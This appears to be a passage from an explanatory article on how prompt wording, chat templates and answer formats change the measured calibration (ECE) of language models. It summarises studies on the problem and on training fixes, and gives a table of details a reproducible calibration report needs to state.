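A model may also fail to state a readable confidence. With one wording of the prompt, Mistral-7B gave one for only 0.2% of the film reviews in SST-2, a failure that an average over all prompts would have hidden. Because of such failures, Karmakar and Chatterjee excluded any combination of model, test and prompt where fewer than 80% of the replies contained a readable number.

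### Whether the spread matters

However, the differences may be small for large pretrained models. Changing the space moved the ECE of Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B by less than half a point. More broadly, *Calibration Is Not Enough* tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 models and found that most gave nearly the same confidence when the prompt changed but the answer did not.

That test compares confidence only across prompts that produced equivalent answers, so it leaves out cases where a new prompt changes the answer. It also favors methods that ignore the answer. In the paper's simulation, an estimator based on each question's difficulty, but not on the model's answer, had an ECE of 1%, and by construction its confidence could not change with the prompt.

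The objection is weaker for the instruction-tuned models that most people use. The chat template raised their ECE by up to 4.9 points, and switching from letters to a number changed GPT-4o mini's ECE by 19 points. Cox and colleagues also found that models trained on human preferences were especially sensitive to the prompt.

Karmakar and Chatterjee measured the gap between each model's best and worst accuracy across four prompts for ten instruction-tuned models, and found no reliable link between that gap and the number of parameters. On SST-2, the gap was 8.4 points for Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and 50 points for Mistral-7B. Their largest model had 7.6 billion parameters, so the finding may not hold for much larger ones.

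Developers might be able to remove the problem by adjusting or training the model. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained on human preferences looked very poorly calibrated, but dividing its logits by 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. That one constant worked for all three suggests that some of the error is a stable property of the model. They did not try the same constant on other prompt formats.

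*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* gives stronger evidence that training can reduce sensitivity to wording. Training 12 models to draw random numbers from stated distributions typically cut their errors on new kinds of distribution by a factor of two to four. The improvement held across four rewordings of the prompt, and the trained models did better with their worst wording than the original models did with their best.

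But here "calibration" has a third meaning, that a model's random choices follow a requested distribution. A model could do this and still be overconfident in its answers. The training also made most of the smaller models worse on a set of general tests, most consistently on school mathematics.

*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) found that training two models to state their confidence brought their stated confidence closer to their accuracy and made it better at separating right answers from wrong ones. However, training a model to rate its confidence in single questions did not reliably help it say which of two questions it was more confident about, or vice versa. Training on both tasks together gave broader gains. Developers can therefore improve calibration in the formats they train on, but they still need to test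 other formats.

Kumar and colleagues found that none of their five prompts consistently gave the best calibration across models and causal graphs, so the best prompt is also hard to choose in advance. Asking Gemma 4 E4B to reason step by step lowered the ECE of its stated confidence on three graphs, but did not consistently make that confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

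### What a calibration report must state

Another team can reproduce an ECE only if it knows the choices that can change it:

| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, whether it is pretrained or instruction-tuned, and its numerical precision | Instruction tuning added 2 to 32 points to the ECE before any template |
| Full text of the prompt, including spaces, the order of its parts and any examples | Llama 3.1 8B's ECE ranged from 0.37% to 6.82% |
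| Chat template, system message and any words that start the reply | The template added 0.2 to 4.9 points |
| Which tokens or words the confidence comes from | GPT-4o mini had an ECE of 24% with letters and 5% with a number |
| Whether the probabilities are raw or renormalized | The choice can change an ECE by tens of points |
| Number and type of bins, and whether ECE counts the top option or all options | Counting all four options can halve the ECE |
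| Which questions, and how many | With 285 questions, chance alone can produce an ECE of about 2% |
| How the program reads the answer, and how many replies it could not read | One wording left Mistral-7B with one readable confidence in 500 |
| Any correction, and the data used to fit it | A correction fitted to one prompt may not suit another |

Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend publishing several of these details. They also keep the models' full replies so that another team can rescore them without rerunning the models. A report should give accuracy and a ranking measure such as AUC alongside ECE, because Gemma 2B's ECE improved while its ranking fell to chance.

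To support a claim about a model over a range of prompts, researchers also have to state how they chose the prompts and give the ECE for each one. An average ECE can hide a prompt with poor calibration, and pooling answers across prompts can cancel errors in opposite directions. If the system will average its predictions over several templates, they should also report the ECE of the averaged predictions.

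For Llama 3.1 8B, a reproducible statement might begin: "The pretrained model had an ECE of 0.50% on MMLU's 14,042 test questions. We used ten equal-width bins, scored only the top option and renormalized probabilities over the four letters. The prompt had no examples and ended at 'Answer:', and we read the probability of each letter with its leading space." It should also report that the ECE was 2.58% with the space in the prompt, and 2.74% or 6.82% with the options before the question.
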